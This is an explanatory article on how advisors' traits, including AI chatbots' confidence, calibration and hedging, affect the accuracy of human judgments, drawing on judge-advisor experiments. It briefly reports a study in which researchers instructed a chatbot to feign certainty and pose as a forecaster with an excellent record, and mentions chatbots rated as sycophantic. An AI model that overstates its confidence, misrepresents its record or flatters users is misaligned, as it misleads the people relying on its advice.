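# How an AI Advisor's Traits Affect the Quality of Human Judgment

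## How experiments measure what advice does to a judgment

Psychologists use the term "advice taking" to mean hearing another opinion when you already hold one, then settling on an answer. A patient does this after seeing a second doctor. People now also do it when they form a view, ask an AI system and then decide for themselves. Researchers have studied advice taking in laboratories since the 1990s, at first with human advisors. In these studies, the "judge" is the person who receives the advice and makes the final decision, and the "advisor" is the person or AI system that gives it.

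A company can train an AI system to sound confident, admit doubt, agree with its users or contradict them. A rating scale is enough to measure how much users like each trait. To find out whether a trait leads people to better answers, an experimenter has to know what they thought before the advice, what the advice was, and what they thought afterwards.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Researchers usually trace the standard design, the judge-advisor system, to Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. A typical version comes from Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*. Thirty students estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. After they had answered all fifteen questions, a computer showed them each question again, along with their own first estimate and an advisor's estimate,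 which it had drawn at random from fifty answers by earlier participants. The student then gave a final estimate. Students didn't learn the correct dates during the experiment, and they earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average, which gave them a reason to use the advice well. In Yaniv's sample question, about the Suez Canal, the student's first estimate is 1905 and the advisor's is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, less than two years from the midpoint of the two estimates.

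The usual measure of what the advice did is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the advice that the judge travels:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the true answer is 100, the judge first estimates 80, and the advisor says 110. A judge who then settles on 89 has moved 9 of the 30 units toward the advice, which is a weight of 0.3, and has an error of 11. A judge who moves halfway, to 95, has a weight of 0.5 and an error of 5. A weight of 0 means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the judge adopted it.

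The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. Researchers commonly score a judge who moves away from the advice as zero, the same as one who ignores it, which raises average weights a little. An average can also hide what individuals do. In Yaniv's study, 58% of the single answers had a weight of 0.3 or less and 22% had a weight of 0.7 or more, so many students kept their own date or largely adopted the other one, and relatively few blended the two evenly. The weight also doesn't measure accuracy, so a judge who relies heavily on a bad advisor still scores high.

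People also take advice for reasons other than accuracy. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking Advice*, trained people to different levels on a task and then offered them advice without further feedback. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help entirely. They also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as a way of sharing responsibility when a mistake would be serious. Bonaccio and Dalal (2006), in *Advice taking and decision-making*, reviewed the field and sorted its variables into inputs, such as the judge's confidence and what the judge knows about the advisor; the process of interaction between judge and advisor; and outputs, such as the weight of advice and the accuracy of the final answer.

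### Why averaging two opinions usually helps

In the example above, the judge was 20 too low and the advisor 10 too high, so averaging partly cancels the two errors. If the advisor had said 90 instead, both would have been too low, and the average of 85 would have missed by 15, the mean of the two errors. For any single question, the average's error is never larger than the mean of the two errors, and it is smaller whenever the estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, as some pairs will over many questions.

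*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) calculates how much advice can improve a judgment, assuming that the judge's and advisor's errors are independent and center on the truth. If the two are equally accurate, averaging their estimates halves the error variance (the average squared error). If they differ, the best weight for the advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of both variances. A judge whose variance is three times the advisor's should therefore give the advice a weight of 0.75. Plain averaging still beats ignoring the advice as long as the advisor's variance is less than three times the judge's. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that both share.

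A judge can get most of the benefit of a second opinion without weighting it exactly right. If she and her advisor are equally accurate, but she wrongly believes that the advisor's error variance is three times her own, she gives the advice a weight of 0.25 under Bednarik and Schultze's formula. Her error variance falls to 62.5% of what it was, whereas averaging would have cut it to 50%, so she still gets three quarters of the possible gain. Yaniv's students gave advice a similar mean weight, 0.27, and their average error fell by a fifth, from 56.2 years to 44.8. Their mean weight was 0.17 below the best one, but Yaniv calculated that adding 0.17 to every weight would have cut the remaining error by only 3 to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

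But a second opinion has to contain information to improve a judgment. In another experiment, Yaniv had the computer generate advice by adding a fixed number of years to the student's first estimate or subtracting it, so that half of the advice pointed toward the truth and half away from it. The students again moved part of the way toward the advice, but their average error barely changed, from 65.6 years to 63.4.

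### How much weight people give to advice

*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) has two central ideas. One is that advisors seem to lose a reputation more easily than they gain one. The other is egocentric discounting, which means giving one's own opinion more weight, relative to the advisor's, than its accuracy warrants. Students in a later study by Yaniv clearly discounted advice in this way. Their advisors came from the same population and were, if anything, slightly more accurate, yet 28 of the 30 students gave the advice an average weight below one half.

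*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 39% of the way toward the advice. The description of the advisor made the largest difference. People moved 32% of the way toward advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% toward those described in neutral terms and 48% toward those who sounded expert. The gap between low and neutral is uncertain, because it is statistically significant in one of the paper's models but Bailey and colleagues treat the two as the same in their discussion. Age, gender and how individualist the judges' culture was did not predict how far people moved. The paper also reports signs of publication bias, which suggests that the true average is somewhat lower than 39%.

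Bailey and colleagues also found that what judges had heard about an advisor's quality predicted how much weight they gave its advice, independently of the other factors. This result matters more to anyone designing an advisor. The advice's actual accuracy did not separately predict the weight, although the team could code accuracy for only about a third of the results and left it out of the main model. Judges respond to cues, which may not match the advice's accuracy. As the team points out, they give too little weight to good advice that sounds poor and too much to poor advice that sounds good. The team could not determine how an advisor's expressed confidence affects the weight, because too few of the studies had recorded it.

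People still give more weight to better advice. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) counts this among the most robust findings of the field, and Yaniv saw traces of it even in his manufactured advice. Students gave more weight to the advice that happened to point toward the truth, presumably because something in their memory supported it.

### Why people discount advice

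One of the most prominent explanations is that judges know why they gave their own answer but usually not why the advisor gave a different one, so their own answer looks better supported. Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed this explanation, and Yaniv found a pattern that fits it. Students who knew more, and so presumably had more reasons for their answers, gave the advice a weight of 0.20, while those who knew less gave it 0.33.

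Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested whether people favor their own answers because they remember the reasons for them. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries and later saw their answers again beside another person's. On one question the experimenters switched the labels. The "other person's" answer was really the participant's own, and the answer labeled as the participant's was an arbitrary number. If remembered reasons explain the preference, participants should have favored the supposed advice on this question. Among the three quarters who did not notice the switch, the weight of this "advice" was 0.39, compared with 0.23 on ordinary questions. That is still well short of half, so they favored the answer labeled as their own. In a later version, which controlled for the effect of having seen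 a number before, the weight was 0.26.

Perhaps people invent reasons on the spot for whatever they take to be their own view. Trouche and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking participants to answer as quickly as possible, and the discounting stayed as strong. They suggest an evolutionary explanation, that mild distrust is a sensible default because other people's interests rarely match ours, and that good arguments or evident expertise can override it. The experiments are clearer evidence against the idea that people discount advice because they have better access to their own reasons than they are for this evolutionary account. They are also weaker evidence about opinions that people have thought through, since a quick guess about life expectancy in Brazil may have few reasons behind it.

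Anchoring and vanity are two other possible reasons people discount advice. On the anchoring account, the judge starts from the first estimate and adjusts too little. Wang and Du (2018), in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, object that discounting also appears when the advice arrives before the judge has seen the task, and that people often do not adjust at all, whereas anchoring predicts some adjustment. On the vanity account, people discount advice because they overrate their own ability compared with the advisor's. People do overrate it, but Trouche and colleagues cite earlier work in which the discounting remained after the researchers had corrected for this.

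Wang and Du favor an explanation that combines confidence in one's own answer with low trust in the advice. In their first experiment, in which people estimated the number of coins in a glass, these two factors together accounted for about half of the variation between participants in the weight they gave the advice. In another experiment, participants gave a weight of 0.51 to advice from an advisor described as trained and 0.20 to advice from an untrained one. The trained advisor's estimates were also more accurate, so the description was not the only influence on the weights.

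Discounting advice may not be foolish. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* grants that participants would earn more if they took more advice, but argues that they bring habits to the laboratory from a world where too much trust can do serious harm. These accounts can all be partly right, but they have different implications for an advisor. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, explanations should help. If they discount it because they distrust the advisor, the advisor needs a track record, or at least the appearance of one.

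Most of these experiments also make the judge commit to an answer before seeing any advice. According to Trouche and colleagues, people who have not yet formed an opinion weigh several advisors' opinions more or less evenly. Someone who asks an AI system before thinking about the question is in the same position, so the egocentric discounting seen in the textbook experiment may not protect them.

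### Whether the label "AI" changes the weight

According to *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans. This is called algorithm aversion. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described an opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people give an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a human. This preference seems to depend on expertise. In an analysis by Rebholz (2023), laypeople gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, while experts treated the two alike and gave less weight to both.

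Later work suggests that the label has a small effect whose direction depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined experiments with 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the domain and the name researchers gave the system. Another meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covered more than 160 studies. According to MIT Sloan, it found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in sales forecasting. Much of this evidence concerns attitudes and preferences rather than weight of advice.

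Studies that measured how much weight people give to advice have sometimes found no effect from labeling its source. Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, gave 118 students exam questions with answers from GPT-3.5, now several generations old. Some students read that the advice came from an "AI chatbot" and others that it came from an "expert", but the weight they gave it did not differ significantly. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. People expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not follow them more. Stating how accurate a source was increased the use of its advice for all three kinds.

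Advisors can leave different impressions without leading to different decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, and also as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Donations did not differ between the groups.

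### When the answer is yes or no

Many decisions are a choice between distinct options, such as when a doctor calls a mole cancerous or harmless, so advice either changes the judge's answer or leaves it the same. For these decisions, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge's response with two rates. The hit rate is how often the judge takes the advice when the judge was initially wrong and the advice was right. The false-alarm rate is how often the judge takes the advice when the judge was initially right and the advice was wrong. A low hit rate indicates underreliance, the rejection of correct advice, and a high false-alarm rate indicates overreliance, the acceptance of wrong advice.

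Let pH be the judge's accuracy alone and pAI the accuracy of the AI system. The accuracy of the final decision is then

pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − pH)pAI·(hit rate)

The first term covers cases where the judge and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the judge is right, the AI is wrong, and the judge keeps the original answer. The third covers cases where the judge is wrong, the AI is right, and the judge switches to the AI's answer. Cases where both are wrong add nothing, because on a yes-or-no question they must have given the same answer, and the formula assumes that people do not change their minds when the advice agrees with them.

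In a hypothetical case, a judge is right 70% of the time and an AI system is right 80% of the time. Both are right in 56% of cases, only the judge in 14%, and only the AI in 24%. Suppose the judge adopts the AI's answer in half the cases where only the AI is right (a hit rate of 0.5) and in 30% of the cases where only the judge was right (a false-alarm rate of 0.3). The final accuracy is then 0.56 + 0.14 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.778. The advice has improved the judge's accuracy by almost eight percentage points, but copying the AI every time would have given 0.80. A judge who always knew which of the two to believe would reach 0.94.

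Suppose the advisor starts to flag its doubtful answers, and the judge's false-alarm rate halves to 0.15 while the hit rate stays the same. Accuracy rises to 0.799. Suppose instead that the advisor becomes more assertive, so the judge follows it more often whether it is right or wrong, and the hit rate rises to 0.7 and the false-alarm rate to 0.5. Accuracy is then 0.798, almost the same as with flagging.

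Signal detection theory, which Berger and colleagues apply here, shows how the two improvements differ in kind. It splits the pair of rates into the judge's general readiness to accept advice and ability to tell right advice from wrong (d′). The last column of the table swaps the two accuracies, so the judge is now more accurate than the advisor.

| Advisor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Accuracy: judge 0.7, AI 0.8 | Accuracy: judge 0.8, AI 0.7 |
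|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.778 | 0.798 |
| Flags doubtful answers | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.04 | 0.799 | 0.834 |
| More assertive | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.798 | 0.778 |

The assertive advisor does not change d′. It makes the judge more compliant, which helps only when the AI is more accurate than the judge. When the accuracies are swapped, the judge's final accuracy falls below the 0.80 they would have reached without advice. Flagging doubt helps in both columns. With pH and pAI fixed, an advisor's trait can improve the final decision only by changing these two rates, and a study that reports only how often people followed the advice combines them into one number.

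The formula also uses the product pH·pAI, which assumes that the judge and the AI make their mistakes independently. Real cases are often hard for both. If both were wrong in 12% of cases instead of the 6% that independence implies, they would disagree less often, and the starting accuracy in the example would drop from 0.778 to 0.766. The example's hit rate of 0.5 and false-alarm rate of 0.3 are invented too. Across ten datasets that Berger and colleagues assembled to compare advice with a procedure that keeps the human and AI judgments separate, the hit rate was 34% and the false-alarm rate was 20%.

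Companies that build AI advisors have published the traits they want them to have. In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks for calibrated uncertainty, meaning the model should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also wants the model to volunteer information the user would want and to give honest assessments without flattery, even when they are unwelcome. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise tells its models to be honest with users and not to be sycophantic. It also gives a rule of thumb that fits the judge-advisor experiment well: the model should express doubt when it would, or should, change what the user does.

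## Advisors that sound more or less confident: seven artificial advisors in a motion task

An AI advisor can report how confident it is in an answer, as a percentage or in words. This helps the judge more when the advisor is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, even if its average confidence stays the same. Suppose an advisor gets five of ten questions right. If it reports 50% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because its average confidence matches its average accuracy, but the judge can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If it reports 90% on the right answers and 10% on the wrong ones, its average confidence is still 50%, but the judge can tell which answers to trust.

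Suppose the judge would also get half of these questions right on her own, and must either keep her answer or take the advisor's. With the advisor that always says 50%, she can expect five right answers out of ten however she chooses. With the other advisor, she can take its answers where it is sure and keep her own for the rest, and expect seven and a half. An advisor that claims 90% on all ten questions is badly overconfident, but it is no worse than the 50% advisor for deciding which answers to trust. She needs an advisor with confidence sensitivity, meaning that its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones case by case.

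*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tests which of an advisor's traits people respond to and how much they gain from doing so. The study varied accuracy as well as average confidence and confidence sensitivity, the last two separately from each other.

### Seven advisors and an ideal judge

Each participant watched a cloud of about 55 dots for half a second. Between 30% and 60% of the dots moved in the same direction, while the rest appeared and disappeared at random. She marked the common direction on a circle and then gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, that her answer was accurate, meaning within a narrow band around the true direction. A random click would have landed in the band about 11% of the time. The screen then showed an advisor's direction and confidence next to her own, and she gave a final answer. After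 each trial she saw the true direction, so she could learn how accurate she and the advisor were. She earned money for accurate first and final answers, and for confidence that tracked her own accuracy.

Each participant spent 54 trials with each of seven advisors. The advisors were presented as artificial, but they were not AI systems in the usual sense. A program generated their answers to fit profiles based on the participant's own accuracy, average confidence and confidence sensitivity. One advisor matched the participant on all three traits. Each of the other six differed on one trait, so comparing it with the matched advisor shows the effect of that trait.

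To find out how much the judges could have gained, Zonca and colleagues built a Bayesian model, which revises probabilities as evidence comes in. On each trial, the model uses the judge's and advisor's directions and confidence ratings, along with both parties' records so far, to compute which true direction would most probably have produced those four responses. It updates the records after the feedback. If one advisor always gives a confidence rating of 80% and another rarely does, the model soon treats that rating differently for each.

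The model is a demanding standard for participants. Zonca and colleagues trained it on 7,680 simulated agents from the same program that produced the advisors, an advantage no participant had. They also acknowledge that it does not account for mental effort. The shortfalls in the table are therefore closer to the most people could gain than to what they could fairly be expected to gain.

| Advisor | Difference from the judge | Shortfall in final accuracy, Experiment 1 (points) | Shortfall, Experiment 2 (points) |
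|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 20 points more accurate | 12 | 10 |
| High sensitivity | Confidence and accuracy correlate at 0.7 | 8 | 6 |
| Copy | None | 4 | 4 |
| Less confident | Average confidence 20 points lower | 4 | Not significant |
| More confident | Average confidence 20 points higher | 3, not significant | Not significant |
| Less accurate | 20 points less accurate | 1, not significant | Not significant |
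| No sensitivity | Confidence and accuracy do not correlate | 0 | Not significant |

For comparison, the correlation between the judges' own confidence and accuracy was about 0.23.

### What the judges gained and what they missed

In Experiment 1, with 46 participants, advice raised average accuracy from 42% to 51%. Accuracy rose by 16 points with the more accurate advisor and by 11 with the high-sensitivity one. No advisor lowered it significantly, not even the one that was 20 points less accurate than the judge. When judge and advisor were about equally accurate, the final answers were more accurate than the first answers of either, as one would expect from averaging.

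The judges fell furthest short of an ideal judge with the best advisors. With the more accurate advisor, they scored 6 points below the advisor, so they would have done better to copy it. An ideal judge would have scored about 6 points above the advisor, because even a less accurate opinion adds information when weighted correctly.

The mean weight of advice, which Zonca and colleagues call influence, was 0.36. This is close to the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across the field, and well below the 0.5 that would have suited advisors who were, on average, as accurate as the judges. It stayed under 0.5 even with the more accurate advisor. The judges did adjust to the advisors, though. The next table shows how much a 20-point lead over the judge raised the weight of advice, as estimated from the paper's regression coefficients.

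| The advisor leads by 20 points in | Judges | Ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.06 | +0.17 |
| Average confidence | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Confidence on this trial, relative to each party's average | +0.10 | +0.14 |

Judges gave an advisor about as much credit for sounding more confident in general as for being right more often. Their response to accuracy was only about a third as strong as it should have been, while their response to average confidence was about twice as strong as it should have been. They also made too little use of changes in confidence from trial to trial, which could have helped them most. This was mainly because they misused the advisor's ratings. They used their own confidence almost as the ideal judge would have, but the shortfall in their use of the advisor's confidence was seven times as large.

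An honest advisor can lose influence by sounding less confident. Judges in Experiment 1 averaged 69% confidence but were right less than half the time. Since the program copied their profiles, most of the advisors were overconfident too. The less confident advisor, whose confidence was set 20 points lower, would have averaged about 49%, close to its actual accuracy. It was probably the best calibrated of the five advisors that matched the judge's accuracy, but the judges gave it less weight because it sounded less sure.

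The more confident advisor did no measurable harm, probably because two errors partly canceled out. Judges generally gave advice too little weight, and the advisor's overstated confidence pushed them back toward the right amount. This works only while the advisor is at least about as good as the judge. Each advisor differed from the judge in one trait, so none was both less accurate and more confident, the combination most likely to mislead.

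The judges noticed differences in the advisors' accuracy much more easily than differences in their confidence sensitivity. After each block, they estimated their own and the advisor's accuracy and confidence. They overestimated both accuracies by around ten points, but they correctly ranked the more accurate advisor above themselves and the less accurate one below. However, their estimates did not significantly distinguish the advisor with a confidence sensitivity correlation of 0.7 from the one with none. They wrongly rated the high-sensitivity advisor as more accurate than themselves, so they apparently noticed that it was good but not that its strength was confidence sensitivity.

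### Telling the judges what the advisors were like

Experiment 2 repeated the task with 43 new participants, but now a screen before each block showed the participant's and the advisor's average accuracy and average confidence as percentages. A graph showed how each one's confidence was distributed over right and wrong answers, with the average for each. Participants still received trial-by-trial feedback. This time they could tell the advisors apart on every trait, including sensitivity.

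It made little difference to their decisions. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53%, and the mean weight of advice was 0.35. With the more accurate advisor, accuracy rose by 17 points, but the judges still did 4 points worse than the advisor. The clearest improvement was with the high-sensitivity advisor, where accuracy rose by 15 points instead of 11. Judges also came closer to the ideal weight when the advisor was more confident than they were. But on a general index of how close each weight was to the ideal, the two experiments did not differ significantly. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a large benefit is unlikely.

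Zonca and colleagues conclude that people combine the information poorly, since they made mistakes even when they had it. They propose two causes. One is egocentric discounting, which here extended to the advisor's confidence as well as its answers. The other is difficulty in applying general knowledge about an advisor to a particular case. The University of Milano-Bicocca's public statement about the study, *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026), compares this difficulty to accepting that an expert knows more on average but thinking, a little too often, that this case is different.

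There is good evidence that ignorance was not the main cause, though it doesn't rule out every kind of ignorance. The participants learned how to read the graph of an advisor's confidence but were not told how to use it. Few people could work out for themselves how much more weight a confident answer deserves when the correlation is 0.7 instead of 0.2. A recommended weight on each trial might have helped where a general profile did not. Carlo Reverberi, one of the researchers, draws a similar lesson for AI in the university's statement, saying that people need help to judge how much weight to give the advice in each decision.

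Participants also differed widely in how much they gained from advice, and those who most needed a good advisor were generally the least able to benefit from one. In the two experiments combined, the third of participants who came closest to the ideal weights gained 13 points on average, and 7 even with the less accurate advisor. The third who were furthest from the ideal weights gained 0 to 2 points with most advisors and lost 4 with the less accurate one. People used advice less well if they were more overconfident or if their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy (low confidence sensitivity). The link with confidence sensitivity held after Zonca and colleagues controlled for differences in accuracy.

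All of these results come from a perceptual task in which the advisors' traits never changed and participants got feedback after every answer. Someone who asks an AI system about a contract or a rash may never find out whether it was right, and research on human advisors suggests that this lack of feedback matters a lot.

### When confidence passes for competence

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, gave the name "confidence heuristic" to the assumption that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. The moderate advisor was reasonably well calibrated. The extreme advisor leaned the same way as the moderate one on every stock but with more confidence, so both made the same number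 of correct calls. Students tended to prefer the extreme advisor and thought it more knowledgeable. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), an early account of the work, two thirds of them would rather have hired the overconfident advisor.

A less damning explanation is that the students preferred the extreme advisor for being closer to the truth on most stocks. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that both advisors were right about 18 of the 24 stocks, and that the extreme one typically added 15 percentage points of confidence. When a stock rose, an advisor who had said 80% looked closer to the truth than one who had said 65%. A student comparing them stock by stock would have found the extreme advisor closer on 18 and further off on 6. The students made no estimates of their own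 and seem to have had no money at stake, so the experiments measured which advisor they preferred, not how that preference affected a decision.

Trusting confident people is reasonable if confidence usually goes with accuracy, but it matters whether people stop once they learn that it doesn't. In Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues' *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), errors damaged witnesses' credibility more when the witnesses had been confident about them. In one experiment from that paper, described in The Psychologist, people at first found the confident one of two witnesses to a car accident more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident one more credible. Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008) explain that people presume confidence is a valid cue until they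 have evidence about a source's calibration, and then go by the calibration.

Sah and colleagues tested this with real advice and prizes for accuracy. In their first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. They knew that their advisor had seen the whole body. The advisor was either about 95% confident or about 30% confident, and was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of these. They then saw five more photographs, with correct advice but no confidence ratings or feedback.

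Participants rated the confident but wrong advisor the least credible, at 2.23, against 2.84 for the one that was wrong but unsure. Among accurate advisors, they rated the confident one more credible than the unsure one, at 4.00 against 3.67. On the last five photographs, participants moved 84% of the way toward advisors that had been right and 54% of the way toward those that had been wrong. Although the confidence those advisors had expressed affected their credibility ratings, it made no significant difference to how far participants moved.

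A second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied access to feedback on the advisor's accuracy. Some participants got the feedback free, some got none, and some could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph.

| Feedback on the advisor | Weight given to confident advisors | Weight given to unsure advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference not significant) |
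| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Without feedback, people almost completely adopted the confident advisor's estimate, whether or not it was right, since they had no way to tell. The condition in which people could buy feedback is closer to ordinary life, where they can usually check an answer with some effort or expense. In that condition, 53% of people with an unsure advisor bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Feedback cost half the maximum prize for a photograph, so declining it may have been sensible. But the price was the same for both groups, so it can't explain why confidence discouraged checking. An overconfident manner therefore makes people follow an advisor further and makes them less likely to find out that they shouldn't.

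The correction can also fail when feedback is plentiful. Judges in the motion task received plenty of feedback but still gave extra weight to advisors with higher average confidence, perhaps because the advisors' errors weren't blatant enough. Overconfidence is much harder to notice in an advisor that is very sure and right almost half the time than in one that is 95% sure and wrong five times in a row, particularly for a judge who is overconfident herself. Sah and colleagues similarly suggest that the stock advisors' confidence may not have been extreme enough for anyone to notice their poor calibration.

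An advisor's confidence also affects how sure people are of themselves. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) reports ten experiments on how people interpret that confidence. When the available information was clear but the advisor sounded uncertain, judges often became less confident even though the advisor agreed with them. This happened most consistently when the advisor was presented as an expert and the judges had been much surer than the advisor. When the information was mixed and the advisor sounded very sure, judges tended to gain confidence if the advisor agreed with them and lose confidence if the advisor disagreed. They paid limited attention to whether the advisor's wording suited the kind of uncertainty they faced.

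### An overconfident assistant that improved forecasts

In Schoenegger, Park and colleagues' *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), an overconfident and badly informed chatbot improved people's judgments, although it should have made them worse if people are drawn to confidence. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online each forecast six quantities for the end of that year, such as the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide, the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean and the exchange rate between the dollar and the ruble. They could consult the chatbot throughout and had to use it at least once.

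Two groups had access to GPT-4-Turbo, which was a leading model at the time but is now several generations old. It could not access the internet. For one group, the researchers instructed it to follow the habits of unusually accurate human forecasters by starting from base rates (how often something happened, or how large a quantity was, in similar past cases), weighing the evidence on both sides and giving a range. For the other group, they instructed it to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no uncertainty and pass itself off as a forecaster with an excellent record. A control group had a weaker model, DaVinci-003, which was instructed not to make forecasts.

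When the researchers asked the assistants the six questions directly, the careful one missed the true values by 4% to 55%. The overconfident one missed by 13% to 471% and did worse on every question. Yet people who used the overconfident assistant made errors 28% smaller than the control group's, and those who used the careful one made errors 24% smaller. The difference between these two groups of users was not statistically significant.

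One question strongly affected this result. It asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the computing power on the network, and some participants seem to have confused it with the price of a bitcoin. The true number was enormous, so people with the overconfident assistant came closer, with a median forecast about 100,000 times higher than the others'. When Schoenegger and colleagues left this question out, people with the careful assistant made errors 41% smaller than the control group's, and people with the overconfident one made errors 29% smaller, a significant difference between the two assistants. They decided on this analysis after seeing the data. Even the overconfident assistant beat the control with or without the question, but the ranking of the two assistants depends on whether it is included.

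Even a poor forecast can help people who have little idea of the answer. Most people don't know roughly how many commercial flights operate in a day, and some guesses will be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The overconfident assistant's forecast was 46% too high on this question, but it still gave people roughly the right order of magnitude. Schoenegger and colleagues attribute most of that group's advantage to fewer wildly wrong answers. The medians, which a few wild answers hardly affect, fit this explanation. Without the Bitcoin question, the median-based error score was 0.28 with the overconfident assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 with the careful assistant. The overconfident assistant helped people who would otherwise have been wildly wrong, but it seems to have made more typical forecasters less accurate.

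Both effects follow mathematically from averaging. People with the overconfident assistant did slightly worse than the control group on the ruble question, which involved a familiar kind of quantity.

The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the effect of information but very little about the effect of confidence. The instructions changed the assistant's forecasts and its manner at the same time, and the control group had a weaker chatbot that gave no numbers. Nobody received the same forecasts in a more cautious tone, so it's possible that the overconfident assistant would have helped more if it had admitted doubt, or helped less because people would have ignored it. There was also no group without a chatbot. Participants did not record a forecast before consulting their chatbot, so a weight of advice cannot be calculated.

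## Assistants that say they are unsure: medical questions and a puzzle task

Unlike the forecasting experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) changed only the opening words of the answers. Some people read an answer that began with a plain "Yes" or "No". Others read the same answer, but it began with a hedge (an expression of uncertainty) such as "I'm not sure, but it seems".

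### A search assistant that was wrong half the time

In September 2023, 404 people recruited online each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. The researchers chose questions that most laypeople can't answer and that a quick web search doesn't settle. Participants could use any source they liked. One of the four groups had no AI. The other three also saw an answer to each question, with links, from "AI system A", a fictional assistant whose answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of its eight answers were wrong. Of these three groups, one saw no hedges, one saw a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but") on half of the answers, and one saw an impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but") on half.

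The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one and couldn't help people decide which answers to trust.

| Group | Final accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% | 2.91 |
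| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% | – |

The first-person hedge raised accuracy by nine points. The impersonal hedge raised it by four, which was not statistically significant. Almost all the improvement came from questions the AI got wrong, so the hedges reduced overreliance without an overall increase in underreliance. Kim and colleagues treat the split between questions the AI got right and those it got wrong as exploratory, because they had not preregistered it.

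The group without AI had the highest accuracy and also worked faster, taking 1.6 minutes per question compared with 2.1 for people who saw the AI's answers without hedges. People without AI based 93% of their answers on their own internet search, compared with 19% in the group that saw no hedges. The assistant was right half the time on yes-or-no questions, which is no better than chance, and it replaced searches that worked much better. The result would probably be different with a more accurate assistant.

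Although the hedges were placed at random, they probably helped by prompting people to check the answers. A general loss of trust would not explain the benefit. When an assistant is right half the time, someone who becomes equally reluctant to accept its right and wrong answers loses as much on the right ones as they gain on the wrong ones, so people must have become better at telling the two apart. In the first-person group, people said they had relied on their own search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. One participant wrote, "When the AI wasn't certain, I searched on Google". The groups as a whole did not differ significantly in how much they searched, though, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

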